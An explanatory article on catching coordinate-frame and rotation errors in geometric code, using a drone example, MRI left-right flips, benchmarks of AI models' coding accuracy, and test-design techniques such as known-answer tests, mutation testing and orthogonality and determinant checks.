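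Geisler and colleagues show how such a bug can go unnoticed, with a computer model of a rabbit under a lamp. To work out how brightly a point on the rabbit is lit, the program subtracts the point's position from the lamp's. The lamp's position is in the world frame, but the point's position is in a frame attached to the rabbit. If the program doesn't convert between them, the lamp in effect turns with the rabbit, and the highlight stays on the same part of the rabbit whichever way it faces. From one side the picture has no visible fault, and even from the other the rabbit looks properly lit to someone who has no correct picture for comparison.

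Uncertainty about coordinate frames takes up time even when there is no bug. Geisler and colleagues found a discussion of the camera in Processing, a graphics programming tool, that ran to 20 comments before a developer concluded that the documentation should make clear what the coordinates were relative to.

### Brain scans with left and right swapped

The drone's second mistake, mirroring an image, also occurs in medical imaging, on a larger scale. A brain-imaging study typically takes a detailed anatomical MRI scan of each person and a series of faster, coarser scans that track brain activity. Each file contains a grid of numbers and a header that records which direction is left. If the header is wrong or missing, software can load the grid with left and right swapped. The two halves of the brain look much alike, so the image still looks normal, but activity on the left appears on the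 right.

*Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data* (Glen, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that left-right flips between a person's activity scans and anatomical scans are widespread in public repositories. AFNI, a software package from the same developers, includes a check for these flips. A post on the project's forum, *Lev-ity vs Dex-terity or Left-righteousness*, says the check has found them in most of the open MRI databases.

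One check for flipped brain scans lines up a person's activity scan with their anatomical scan, then mirrors the activity scan and lines it up again. If the mirrored version fits better, one of the scans is probably flipped. *Quality control practices in FMRI analysis* demonstrates the check on a group in which two people's scans appeared to have a flip. A reviewer can confirm the result by eye, ideally by looking at the folded surface at the top of the brain, where the two halves differ more than they do lower down or deeper inside.

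This check reveals that two scans disagree, but not which is right. If both are flipped, they agree and the check passes. To find out, someone has to put a marker in the scanner, such as a vitamin E capsule on one side of the person's head. Even that depends on a convention, since laboratories can choose different sides. The forum post suggests, perhaps not entirely seriously, that people hold their left hand beside their head during the scan, with the fingers in an L shape.

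Old data can be impossible to repair without the original files. OpenfMRI's *dataset orientation issues*, last updated in December 2017, lists datasets with faulty orientation information, many of them from a single source. The repository converted the scanner's original files again where they survived, and otherwise set an approximate orientation based on the scanning procedure in use at the time. That is enough to tell left from right if the laboratory followed its usual procedure, but the person's exact position in the scanner is lost.

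### How AI models scored on vision code

Cases like these can't show how often geometric errors happen, because they include only the errors that somebody caught. But researchers can measure an AI model's error rate by giving it tasks with known answers.

In *Benchmarking PhD-Level Coding in 3D Geometric Computer Vision*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a test called GeoCodeBench from 100 functions in the published code of 2025 research papers on computer vision. For each function, they removed the body and gave a model the text of the research paper, the rest of the source file and a template to fill in. The model had one attempt and could not run its code. An AI coding tool wrote ten tests per function, and human experts reviewed them. Each test runs the original function and the model's version on the same input, and the model passes if the outputs match within a small tolerance.

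The eight models date from 2025 or earlier. The last column covers the 24 functions that deal with geometric transformations, such as converting coordinates or projecting points into an image.

| Model | All functions | Geometric transformations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.6% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.4% | 41.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 26.9% | 40.9% |
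| Qwen3-Coder | 23.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14.3% | 21.3% |

Gemini's lead over GPT-5 in the last column is about half a test out of 240, which is too small to be meaningful. For every model, the most common failures were functional errors, in which valid code computed the wrong thing. Errors in the type or shape of the data were also frequent, but a user would probably notice many of them because they tend to stop the program.

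The percentages are easy to misread. If a model's version of function i passes pᵢ of its Tᵢ tests, the score over N functions is

score = (1/N) · (p₁/T₁ + p₂/T₂ + … + p_N/T_N).

A function that passes half its tests adds half a point to the score, although nobody could safely use it. GPT-5 scored 36.6%, so at most 36 of the 100 functions passed every test, and the number could be much lower.

In the drone example, wrong code can get partial credit. Suppose the original function uses the heading matrix R and a model writes Rᵀ. The two matrices are the same when the heading is 0° or 180°, so if only two of the ten tests use one of those headings, the transposed version scores 20%. Code that gets the sign of "left" wrong also passes any test in which the obstacle is straight ahead.

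### The textbook definition in the wrong place

The original function is the standard for correctness, so a model can also fail when its mathematics is sound. For example, a model that stores quaternions with q₀ first fails if the original puts it last, even if the model's code would be right in another project. This is a fair way to grade code that has to work with the rest of a program, as long as the model could find out which convention applied. For some functions with more than one correct solution, Li and colleagues tightened the template or relaxed the tests.

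Their examples of failures include several mismatches of this kind. In one, a function had to return the distance from the centre of an ellipsoid to its surface in the direction of a given point. The model's code instead returned a standard statistical measure of the point's distance relative to the size of the ellipsoid. For a sphere with a radius of 2 m and a point 6 m from its centre, the right answer is 2 m, but the code would return 3, with no unit. The code handled the shift, rotation and scaling correctly but computed a different quantity.

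Another function calculates how light reflects off a surface. The helper functions expected the square of the surface's roughness, but the model passed the roughness itself, in a variable still named as if it were squared. For a roughness of 0.3, the helpers should receive 0.09. If they receive 0.3 instead, they treat the roughness as √0.3, or about 0.55, so a fairly shiny object looks much duller. A reviewer who sees a dull object in the picture has no reason to suspect an error. The mistake has no effect at a roughness of exactly 0 or 1, because each of those numbers equals its own square.

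Li and colleagues conclude that models tend to fall back on the most common textbook definition when a project requires a different one. The examples fit this conclusion, but there are only a few, chosen by hand. The tendency is a concern for any work that depends on conventions, because the most common choice is often wrong for the project. If so, models may do better when someone states the convention explicitly.

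A model's accuracy also depends on how a problem is written. In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 158 school geometry problems, each written in three equivalent forms: as a description of shapes, with coordinates and with vectors. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60% of the problems written as descriptions but 46% of those written with vectors, the form closest to the drone's code. When the researchers told models to rewrite a problem as a description before solving it, accuracy on the vector versions rose by up to 52 percentage points, although the weakest models did not improve. The problems required numerical answers, so the effect on code may be different.

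### With feedback and five attempts

GeoCodeBench's models had a single attempt, but people who write code with AI usually let it try again. *GeoBuildBench* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2026) allowed up to five attempts at each of 489 plane-geometry problems from Chinese textbooks. The model has to write a short program that draws the figure, using commands such as "line through two points" or "intersection". It has to construct parallel lines and can't just declare two lines parallel. After each attempt, a checker returns the drawing and a list of missing objects and unmet conditions.

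GPT-5.1 produced a correct figure for 78.9% of the problems and Gemini 3 Flash for 75.3%. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse, with Qwen3-VL at 42.2% and Llama 3.2 at 21.3%. GPT-5.1 failed on about 103 problems even after receiving the checker's feedback on its errors. Most failures across the four models were missing objects and violated relations. Kim and colleagues point out that a figure can look reasonable to a person while breaking a relation the problem requires.

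Removing the drawings changed the two open-weight models' success rates only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL's fell from 42.2% to 39.1%, and Llama 3.2's rose from 21.3% to 23.1%.

These success rates are probably higher than the models would achieve in everyday use, because someone had already written down every condition in a form that a program could check. A person who asks for drone software rarely has such a list. Checking these conditions would also miss one of the drone's two errors. They cover properties such as lengths, angles and parallel lines, which stay the same in a mirror image, and the checker accepts an angle measured in either direction, so a mirrored triangle passes. That is reasonable for a textbook exercise, which seldom specifies whether the corners run clockwise, but drone software has to get left and right correct.

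### Simulations that run and are wrong

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, August 2026) gives the most informative figures on the gap between code that runs and code that is correct. The study asked 34 models to turn written descriptions of mechanical systems, ranging from a pendulum to a slider-crank mechanism and a small car, into simulations. Each description gives masses, lengths and positions, and the model writes Python code that places the parts, joins them and sets them moving. The study tested each model on 50 tasks with rigid parts, using 20 random sets of numbers per task, for 1,000 runs per model.

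The researchers compared each simulation with one that experts had written for the same task. They checked whether the code ran, whether the same kinds of parts were connected in the same way, whether everything moved the same way over time, and whether all the masses, positions and other settings matched.

| Model | Ran | Moved the same way | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.7% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
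| GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| Eight best open-weight models, average | 90.1% | 77.5% | 73.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8's code almost always ran, so running was little evidence that it was correct. Of the 997 simulations that ran, 83 (about one in twelve) failed at least one check. For the open-weight models, 17.1% of all runs executed but were incorrect, a gap that Gerstmayr and colleagues describe as "hard-to-detect physical or kinematic errors".

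Some of those 83 may have been harmless. In 47 of them, the parts moved correctly but the code failed on something else, such as a wrong setting. An object in free fall, one of the study's tasks, moves the same way whatever its mass, so a simulation with the wrong mass would still give the right motion. The mistake would matter if someone reused the code with a spring attached, just as the drone's wrongly ordered turns matter once it dips its nose.

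Letting a model reason before answering reduced geometric errors in particular. Across five open-weight models, the average number of runs with misplaced connection points fell from about 42 to 13 in 1,000, and the number with wrongly placed or oriented bodies fell from about 23 to 5. But the models produced up to 21 times as much text when reasoning, and the overall success rates of two of them fell by more than four percentage points.

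The harder tasks used flexible parts. A model had to build each part as an exact three-dimensional shape and then assemble the parts into a machine. Any mistake meant failure. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 65.4% of 240 attempts and GPT-5.2 in 59.6%.

One of these tasks was to stand a table on the ground. The origin of the table's coordinate frame was in the middle of the tabletop, so its correct height was the height of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many models used only the height of the legs. With 70 cm legs and a top 4 cm thick, this puts the origin at 70 cm instead of 72 cm and sinks the table's feet 2 cm into the floor, which is easy to overlook in a picture of the whole table.

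The experts' simulations also contained mistakes. When Gerstmayr and colleagues reviewed the tasks that the best models had failed, they had to revise the task descriptions and their own reference code several times. They estimate that the best model uncovered roughly as many human errors in this material as it made on the rigid-body tasks.

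## Writing down the conventions and choosing test cases

Whether `R.T @ b` is a mistake depends on which way R converts, so the reviewer's first task is to write such conventions on one page, preferably before reading any code. The reviewer can then compare the code with the page and take the expected answers for tests from it.

### The drone's convention sheet

Furgale (2014), in *Representing Robot Pose*, proposes a minimum of documentation after watching students lose many hours to unclear software and datasets. It consists of a diagram of the frames, a statement of how the stored numbers become a matrix, and a statement of which matrix that is. Furgale doesn't argue for any particular convention, only for writing the chosen one down. For the drone, the page could look like this:

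| Item | Convention |
|---|---|
| Map frame | origin at a fixed point on the ground; x east, y north, z up |
| Body frame | origin at the drone; x forward, y left, z up |
| Camera frame | origin at the lens, in the same place as the body origin; x right, y down, z forward |
| Left and right | from the drone's point of view, looking forward |
| Units | metres and degrees; the program converts degrees to radians before taking a sine or cosine |
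| Heading | 0° facing east, increasing anticlockwise seen from above |
| Tilt and roll | positive tilt lowers the nose; positive roll lowers the right side |
| Combined turns | R = heading matrix · tilt matrix · roll matrix |
| Quaternion | q₀ first; Hamilton's multiplication |
| R and t | R multiplies body coordinates, and m = R·b + t gives map coordinates; t is the drone's position on the map |
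| Worked example | drone at (10, 4, 3), level, heading 30°: camera (1, 2, 5), body (5, −1, −2), map (14.83, 5.63, 1) |

The row for R and t deliberately avoids the word "transform". Lacroix's *Conventions*, a page of house rules for a robotics project, requires anyone who writes "transform" to say from which frame to which frame. This rule is good but not enough, because "from" and "to" can refer to either the frames or the data. Zivid's *Position, Orientation and Coordinate Transformations*, a guide from a maker of 3D cameras, uses the name `a_to_b_transform` for the matrix that takes points from frame b to frame a. Its alternative name, `b_pose_in_a_frame`, is much harder to misread. It is safest to state what R multiplies and what the result is.

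Writing the combined turns as a product avoids a similar confusion, where two people could agree on the matrix but disagree about how to describe it. DFKI's *Transformation Ambiguities and Conventions*, part of the documentation for a Python library, explains that a turn R₁ followed by a turn R₂ gives R₂·R₁ if both axes stay fixed in space, and R₁·R₂ if the second axis moves with the object. The product on the sheet can therefore be correctly described as roll, tilt and heading about fixed axes, or as heading, tilt and roll about the drone's own axes.

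If the drone carries a compass, its readings use a different convention from the heading row. Open Robotics notes that a compass bearing is zero at north and increases clockwise, and expects the software that reads the hardware to convert it. The conversion is heading = 90° − bearing, so the drone's heading of 30° is a bearing of 60°.

Abbreviations can make even a careful convention sheet ambiguous. In medical imaging, a three-letter code such as "RAS" (right, anterior, superior) describes a scan's axes. In some software the letters give the direction each axis points towards, and in other software the direction it comes from, so the same orientation is "RAS" in one program and "LPI" (left, posterior, inferior) in another. In ITK, a widely used imaging library, the preferred names are now ones such as "RightToLeft", which give both ends of the axis.

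If the program also handles pixels, the sheet needs a fourth frame. A set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes uses the same body and camera axes as the drone and puts the image's origin in the top left corner, with x pointing right and y pointing down.

Furgale also recommends carrying the notation into the code and listing the frames in a comment on every function. For the drone, that might give:

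```
# frames: body, map
p_map = R_map_from_body @ p_body + t_map
```

The word "body" now appears on both sides of the multiplication sign. A stray `.T` after the matrix would mean its input should be in map coordinates, and a reader who knows only that rule could spot the mismatch.

Most of the sheet requires no knowledge of geometry. For example, anyone can look at the drone and see which way the camera points. The quaternion row is harder, and a reviewer may have to rely on the library's documentation or the two short tests that Sommer and colleagues suggest.

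### Expected answers from plain facts

A person facing north has east on their right. That fact is enough for a known-answer test, whose expected result comes from outside the code. If the drone is at (10, 4, 3), level and facing north, and the obstacle is one metre to its right, two down and five ahead, then the obstacle is one metre east of the drone, five north and two below, which is (11, 9, 1) on the map. The reviewer can work this out without the sines and cosines that the program has to use.

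The test catches each of the drone's original mistakes. With the heading rotation transposed, the code returns (9, −1, 1), and with the sign of "left" missed, it returns (9, 9, 1). The second result points to the cause, because its only error is that the obstacle is one metre west of the drone instead of one metre east. Code with both mistakes also fails, returning (11, −1, 1). That code would have passed a simpler test with an object only to the right, because each mistake turns east into west and the two cancel out.

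Other fields have long relied on tests of this kind. OSGeo, a foundation for open-source mapping software, hosts a test file. Each line gives one location in two coordinate systems and the tolerance for the comparison. The values come from reputable sources outside the development team, but the accuracy of those sources is not always known. According to the file, the tolerances should not be read as a measure of the software's accuracy. IOGP, the international association of oil and gas producers, maintains public checklists and test data for coordinate software and scores programs on them.

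Researchers can also include a known answer in the data itself. *Northwestern University Schizophrenia Data and Software Tool (NUSDAST)* describes placing a vitamin E capsule on the left side of every subject's forehead for brain scans. The researchers later converted the scans to the Analyze file format, and Glen and colleagues warn that older Analyze files lack accurate orientation information. The capsule is still visible in the image and marks the left side, whatever the file's header contains.

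An expected answer is useful only if it is right. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of automatically generated tests, separates the faulty programs that a set of inputs could expose from those it does expose when the expected outputs must also be correct. In *Learning from Other People's Mistakes* (2007), Cheng and Smith of the Aerospace Corporation, which investigates US spacecraft failures, describe a satellite that tumbled after release because a "known" answer was wrong. A test engineer had set the direction of its magnetic steering rods without realising that the Earth's magnetic north pole, as physicists define it, is in Antarctica.

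Confusing left and right is a more ordinary source of wrong answers. *Visual and Verbal Processes in Right-Left Confusion* notes that people rarely confuse up with down or front with back, but do confuse right with left. *Understanding never events*, a study of right-left confusion in surgery, cites research in which 14.2% of people reported often confusing the two and 8.4% made errors in tasks. A reviewer who has this difficulty could draw the scene on a map with north at the top, or ask a second person to work out the answer independently.

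The program itself is the worst source for an expected answer. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examines tests whose expected value changes along with the fault, so they pass whatever the code does. Copying the position that the drone's code prints and using it as the expected answer creates a similar problem. The test can detect a later change, but it can't show that the original position was correct.

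The same work describes an expectation that was independent but too loose. A check on collision-avoidance software required one of two aircraft to climb and the other to descend. Code that swapped the two aircraft still passed, because the check did not specify which one should climb. For the drone, "the obstacle is one metre to the side" would also be too loose, because it does not specify which side.

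### Inputs that hide errors

A test can miss a reversed connection or sensor if it doesn't check direction. Before the launch of Skipper, a US-Russian spacecraft, engineers measured how much current flowed between its solar panels and its battery, but not in which direction. According to the Aerospace Corporation, the panels' connections were backwards, and the battery drained in orbit. Genesis, a capsule that brought samples of the solar wind back to Earth in 2004, crashed because its deceleration sensors were the wrong way round. Young and Novack (2017) explain in *Lost in Translation* that the project had planned to spin the sensors in a centrifuge to check their direction, but inspected the drawings instead. Managers believed that another test, a quick lift, had replaced the centrifuge test.

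On Skipper, a better check of the same current would have been enough. Other errors show up only with a different input. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) reports an experiment with ten planted faults, five of which escaped an existing set of tests. Two of the five changed something inside the program that a better check might have detected. The other three had no effect when the program ran on the existing inputs, so only new inputs could expose them.

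In geometric code, several natural first choices are uninformative inputs, on which the right and the wrong code give the same result.

A test with the drone facing west can't detect a transposed heading matrix. West is a half turn from east, and a half turn is its own inverse. Since the inverse of a rotation matrix is its transpose, R = Rᵀ. A test facing east can't detect the mistake either, because R is then the identity. At any other heading θ, the right code turns the obstacle by θ and the wrong code turns it by −θ. The two answers lie 2θ apart on a circle around the drone, and the distance between them is 2·d·|sin θ|, where d is the obstacle's horizontal distance. At 30° this is the 5.1 m of the original example. It is greatest, at 10.2 m, when the drone faces north or south, so those are the best headings for a test, and they are also the easiest to reason about.

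Testing with a level drone won't reveal rotations applied in the wrong order. The drone turns only about the vertical axis, and rotations about one axis add their angles, so the order doesn't matter. Adding a second axis doesn't always reveal the mistake. A half turn about x flips the signs of y and z, and a half turn about y flips the signs of x and z. Sign flips can happen in any order, so these two rotations also commute. Quarter turns about two different axes don't commute, so they can expose the error.

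An obstacle straight ahead won't reveal a left-right flip, because its sideways coordinate is 0 and −0 = 0. This is an easy mistake to make, since most people would put a test object in the middle of the picture. The flip shifts an obstacle by twice its sideways distance from the centre, so an obstacle only slightly off centre barely reveals the error.

The quaternion (½, ½, ½, ½), which describes a drone facing north with its right side down, can't reveal that a program has the components in the wrong order. All four are equal, so reordering them changes nothing, even though none of them is zero. If the program reads wxyz as xyzw, the only other orientation that hides the error is (½, −½, ½, −½), which becomes its own negative and so represents the same rotation. The identity, (1, 0, 0, 0), reveals the error despite its three zeros, because the program reads it as a half turn about the x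 axis. The error stays hidden if the obstacle is straight ahead, however, because a half turn about that axis leaves it in place.

Two more inputs that hide errors are easy to overlook. If the drone is at the map's origin, the test won't catch a forgotten shift, because adding (0, 0, 0) has no effect. If the drone faces north-east, the test won't catch a compass bearing passed in as a heading, because 45° clockwise from north and 45° anticlockwise from east are the same direction.

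### Why the obstacle is at (1, 2, 5)

Converting between frames with parallel axes, such as the drone's camera and body frames, means putting three coordinates in some order and changing some of the signs. There are 3·2·1 = 6 orders and 2·2·2 = 8 combinations of signs, so 48 possibilities, one of which is right. ITK lists all 48 by name. A single test point can tell them all apart if its coordinates have three different sizes and none is zero. Each size then shows where that coordinate went, and each sign shows whether the code flipped it. Other points leave some of the possibilities looking alike:

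| Test point | Different results from the 48 possibilities |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5) | 6 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 8 |
| (0, 2, 5) | 24 |
| (1, 1, 5) | 24 |
| (1, 2, 5) | 48 |

If the drone rotates only in quarter turns, its rotation also just reorders coordinates and flips signs, so the whole calculation from camera to map is still one of the 48 such operations plus a shift. This is another reason to test at right angles, because a wrong answer then consists of the familiar numbers 1, 2 and 5 in the wrong places, and the reviewer can see which one moved.

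A single test point can't distinguish all rotations at arbitrary angles. Applying one rotation and then undoing another is itself a rotation, so it leaves the points on some axis fixed, and a test point on that axis gives the same result for both rotations. Adding a second point off the line through the origin and the first solves this, because two rotations that agree on both points also agree on the direction perpendicular to both, and therefore everywhere.

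### A wrong subscript that most simple tests miss

The mathematician John D. Cook published *Converting between quaternions and rotation matrices* in May 2025 with a typo in the printed formula. The last entry of the matrix's second row should be 2(q₂q₃ − q₀q₁), but the post had 2(q₁q₃ − q₀q₁). A reader emailed him about it roughly a year later, as Cook describes in *Quaternion Rotations, Claude, and Lean*. The post's random tests had passed because they ran its Python code, which had the right subscript, but anyone who copied the printed formula got the wrong matrix. Cook now often generates the formula from the code, or the code from the formula, to avoid such differences.

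Subtracting the printed entry from the right one shows when the typo matters:

2(q₂q₃ − q₀q₁) − 2(q₁q₃ − q₀q₁) = 2q₃(q₂ − q₁)

The difference is zero whenever q₃ = 0 or q₁ = q₂. A rotation about the x axis has q₂ = q₃ = 0, one about y has q₁ = q₃ = 0, and one about z has q₁ = q₂ = 0. Testing rotations about a single coordinate axis therefore won't reveal the typo, whatever the angle, so quarter turns about all three axes would pass. The quaternion (½, ½, ½, ½) won't reveal it either, because q₁ = q₂.

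The unit quaternion (1, 2, 3, 4)/√30 exposes it. The right entry is 2(12 − 2)/30 = 0.67, and the printed one is 2(8 − 2)/30 = 0.40. The complete matrix is easy to write down in fifteenths:

```
               | -10     2    11 |
  R  =  1/15 · |  10    -5    10 |
               |   5    14     2 |
```

With the typo, the 10 at the end of the second row becomes a 6. This quaternion works for the same reason as the point (1, 2, 5). The six products of two different components are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 (each divided by 30). No two are equal, so writing one in place of another always changes the entry. The formula's many terms create many chances for a typo, according to computer graphics notes from the University of Illinois. Taking the expected matrix from a second source also helps. Sommer and colleagues print the same formula with the components numbered from 1 to 4, so the same entry is 2(q₃q₄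 − q₂q₁), and copying between the two numbering schemes can introduce another error.

The typo would be hard to notice in ordinary flight. It has no effect while the drone is level. With the heading at 30° and the nose 10° down, it changes the entry by 0.055, which moves the obstacle 11 cm to the north.

An earlier copy of *Converting between quaternions and rotation matrices* had a second error, in the formula for converting a matrix back to a quaternion. It took the sign of q₁ from r₃₂ − r₃₂, which is always zero, instead of r₃₂ − r₂₃. Read literally, the formula makes q₁ zero for every rotation. A level drone has q₁ = 0 anyway, so testing level headings would not reveal this error either.

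The Python code for this step has the right subscripts but fails on exact half turns. A half turn has q₀ = 0, which makes the matrix symmetric, so r₃₂ − r₂₃ and the two similar differences are all zero. The code multiplies by the signs of these differences, and NumPy defines the sign of zero as zero. For a drone facing west, whose matrix has −1, −1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the code returns (0, 0, 0, 0), which isn't a rotation. Ten random rotations are very unlikely to include an exact half turn, so the west-facing case is a useful test for this error, even though its symmetric matrix can't reveal a transposition.

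### Seven mistakes, five test cases

Mutation testing checks whether a test can catch errors by breaking the code on purpose and seeing if the test fails. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) calls each altered program a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it can tell it from the original program, and a mutant that no test kills survives. Some mutants survive because they are equivalent to the original. For example, if the drone's code used −q in place of q, no test input could reveal the change, because the code would still put every obstacle in the right place.

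The next table lists seven mistakes, introduced one at a time into a program that builds a quaternion from the drone's heading, tilt and roll, converts it to a matrix and places the obstacle on the map. The drone is away from the map's origin in every case. The obstacle is five metres straight ahead in the first case and at (1, 2, 5) in the camera frame in the others.

| Mistake | East, level, obstacle straight ahead | West, level | North, level | North, right side down | North, nose straight down |
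|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation transposed | missed | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Turns in the wrong order | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Sign of "left" missed | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Quaternion order wxyz read as xyzw | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| Cook's typo in the matrix | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Degrees used as radians | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught |
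| Drone's position not added | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught |

The first case catches only the forgotten shift, though it is probably the one most people would try first. The last case catches all seven mistakes, so no other case is needed to cover them.

Its expected answer takes a little more thought than the level one. Suppose the drone is at (10, 4, 10), high enough to keep the obstacle above ground. It faces north and dips its nose until the camera looks straight down. What was ahead is now below, and right is still east. The bottom of the picture points south, as it does for a person who faces north and looks down at their own feet. The obstacle is therefore one metre east, two south and five below, at (11, 2, 5). Each mistake gives a different wrong answer:

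| Code | Obstacle on the map |
|---|---|
| Correct | (11, 2, 5) |
| Rotation transposed | (12, −1, 9) |
| Turns in the wrong order | (8, 9, 9) |
| Sign of "left" missed | (9, 2, 5) |
| Quaternion order wxyz read as xyzw | (11, 6, 15) |
| Cook's typo in the matrix | (11, 4, 5) |
| Degrees used as radians | (12.70, 0.85, 6.43) |
| Drone's position not added | (1, −2, −5) |

Two mistakes can cancel each other, so the test case also has to catch pairs. None of the 21 possible pairs of the seven mistakes produces the correct position, (11, 2, 5). The compass error and stray transpose, which cancelled at every level heading, together put the obstacle at (12, 9, 11) in this case.

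The nose-down case is enough only for the mistakes in the table. Its quaternion is (½, −½, ½, ½), and because the components all have the same size, many other wrong subscripts would go unnoticed. Checking the matrix for (1, 2, 3, 4)/√30 catches those. If the program converts a matrix back to a quaternion, it also needs a test with a rotation of exactly half a turn. The level case facing north is still worth running first, because its expected answer is the easiest to get right and a failure there is the easiest to understand.

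## Properties a correct transform must have, and what each one misses

A known-answer test needs somebody to work out where the obstacle should be, which is practical for only a few positions of the drone. A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input, such as "distances do not change", so a program can check it wherever the drone is, without an expected answer. Seven properties apply to the drone's code, listed here roughly from weak to strong.

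### Distances

Two objects that are five metres apart must also be five metres apart on the map. If f is the whole conversion from camera to map, then for any two points u and v

|f(u) − f(v)| = |u − v|,

where the bars mean length.

Suppose the camera also detects a tree at (−2, 2, 9), which is two metres to the left, two down and nine ahead. The obstacle is at (1, 2, 5), so the tree and the obstacle differ by 3, 0 and 4 m along the three axes and are 5 m apart.

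| Version | Obstacle on the map | Tree on the map | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (14.83, 5.63, 1) | (16.79, 10.23, 1) | 5 m |
| Heading rotation transposed | (13.83, 0.63, 1) | (18.79, 1.23, 1) | 5 m |
| Sign of "left" missed | (13.83, 7.37, 1) | (18.79, 6.77, 1) | 5 m |
| sin θ instead of −sin θ | (13.83, 5.63, 1) | (18.79, 10.23, 1) | 6.77 m |

The check catches the last version, in which the heading matrix is missing its minus sign and no longer describes a rotation, but it misses the drone's two original mistakes.

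Code that omits the shift also passes, because the omission displaces the obstacle and the tree by the same amount. Measuring the obstacle's distance from the drone's camera catches the error. The obstacle is 5.48 m from the camera, so its map position must be 5.48 m from the camera's map position, (10, 4, 3). Without the shift, the code puts the obstacle at (4.83, 1.63, −2), which is 7.57 m away.

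### RᵀR = I

The second property looks at the matrix instead of at pairs of points. The drone's code may not contain a single matrix for the whole conversion, but a reviewer can extract one by converting four points: the camera's origin and the points one metre along each of its axes. Subtracting the converted origin from the other three results gives the columns:

```
        |  0.5     0    0.866 |
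  A  =  | -0.866   0    0.5   |
        |  0      -1    0     |
```

This is the product R·C from the original example. The condition for A is AᵀA = I, which is equivalent to preserving distances because the squared length of A·v is vᵀAᵀA·v. One matrix calculation therefore checks every pair of points, whereas a distance test checks only the pair it uses. With the minus sign missing, for instance, an obstacle and a tree directly behind it would still be the right distance apart, because each column of the faulty heading matrix has unit length. The matrix condition would still fail, because the first two columns of that matrix have a dot product of 0.866 instead of 0.

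Both original mistakes pass the orthogonality check. For the transposed matrix, (Rᵀ)ᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ = I. For the mirror S, which swaps left and right, (RS)ᵀ(RS) = SᵀRᵀRS = SᵀS = I.

The check can also reject a correct matrix. By default, pytransform3d, a Python library for transforms, allows an error of one millionth. If someone types the heading matrix with three decimals, the first column's squared length is 0.866² + 0.5² = 0.999956, which is too far from 1. Computing the sines and cosines in the program or allowing a larger error fixes this.

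A more serious problem is that some libraries repair the matrix first. If the input to SciPy's matrix-reading function is not orthogonal, SciPy replaces it with an orthogonal approximation. In an example from its documentation, a quarter turn with every entry halved comes back as a proper quarter turn. This helps with rounding errors but hides real mistakes. The closest rotation to the heading matrix with the missing minus sign is the identity, which leaves directions unchanged, so a program that substitutes the closest rotation treats the drone as facing east. The obstacle lands at (15, 3, 1), 2.6 m off, and the repaired matrix passes every validity test. A reviewer therefore has to check the matrix before the library receives it. SciPy can also skip the repair to save time, but its documentation warns that an invalid matrix will then "silently lead to incorrect results".

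### Determinant +1

The determinant is the first property that distinguishes the drone's two mistakes. For the whole conversion, it is +1 when the code is correct, +1 when the heading rotation is transposed, and −1 when the sign of "left" is missed. Checking the determinant therefore detects the mirroring caused by the missed sign but not the transpose, because a matrix and its transpose have the same determinant.

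Testing the heading matrix R alone would not reveal the missed sign, because R is correct and the error is in the step from camera to body. The determinant test is also insufficient without the previous property, because a matrix that doubles one axis and halves another has determinant 1 but isn't a rotation.

Programs that fit a rotation to measurements need this check in normal operation. One example is a program that finds the rotation between two frames from the positions of several points in both. Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall (2019) explain the standard method in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm*. The algorithm computes a matrix M from the two sets of points and factors it as M = V·S·Wᵀ, where V and W are orthogonal and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers in descending order. The best orthogonal fit is W·Vᵀ, but this may be a reflection, so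 the algorithm computes the determinant of V·W and, if it is negative, changes the sign of the last column of W before multiplying. *Camera Pose Revisited*, a 2026 paper on working out a camera's position and orientation, still uses the same correction.

The correction guarantees determinant +1 even if the data are mirrored, so the error shows up in the fit instead. If one set of points is an exact mirror image of the other, the best rotation misses each point by twice its distance from the plane that fits the points best. For points on a flat board, that distance is zero. A mirrored board looks the same as a board seen from behind, so a rotation fits it perfectly and the mistake goes unnoticed. Using points at several depths avoids this.

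A determinant of −1 can be correct. If the drone's data go to Unreal Engine, whose frames are left-handed, the correct conversion has determinant −1. By default, *validate_rotation* in PyVista, a Python library for 3D graphics, accepts both +1 and −1, so a programmer who wants to check for mirroring has to specify a handedness. The convention sheet has to list the correct one.

### Cross products

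The cross product of two vectors, u × v, is a third vector at right angles to both:

u × v = (u₂v₃ − u₃v₂, u₃v₁ − u₁v₃, u₁v₂ − u₂v₁).

Its direction follows the right-hand rule, which is why it can detect a mirror. For a rotation A, it makes no difference whether the program takes the cross product before or after converting:

A·(u × v) = (A·u) × (A·v).

In the camera frame, right × down = forward. The correct code converts right to (0.5, −0.866, 0) and down to (0, 0, −1). Their cross product is (0.866, 0.5, 0), which matches the converted forward vector. If the code misses the sign of "left", right becomes (−0.5, 0.866, 0) and the cross product becomes (−0.866, −0.5, 0), which points out of the back of the drone. The check doesn't catch the transposed version, where the cross product and the converted forward vector are both (0.866, −0.5, 0).

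The condition (A·u) × (A·v) = A·(u × v) for all u and v covers the previous two properties. For any invertible matrix A, the left side equals det(A)·(A⁻¹)ᵀ·(u × v). If the condition holds, then A·Aᵀ = det(A)·I, and taking determinants of both sides shows that det(A) = 1, so A is a rotation. The only other matrix that passes is the zero matrix.

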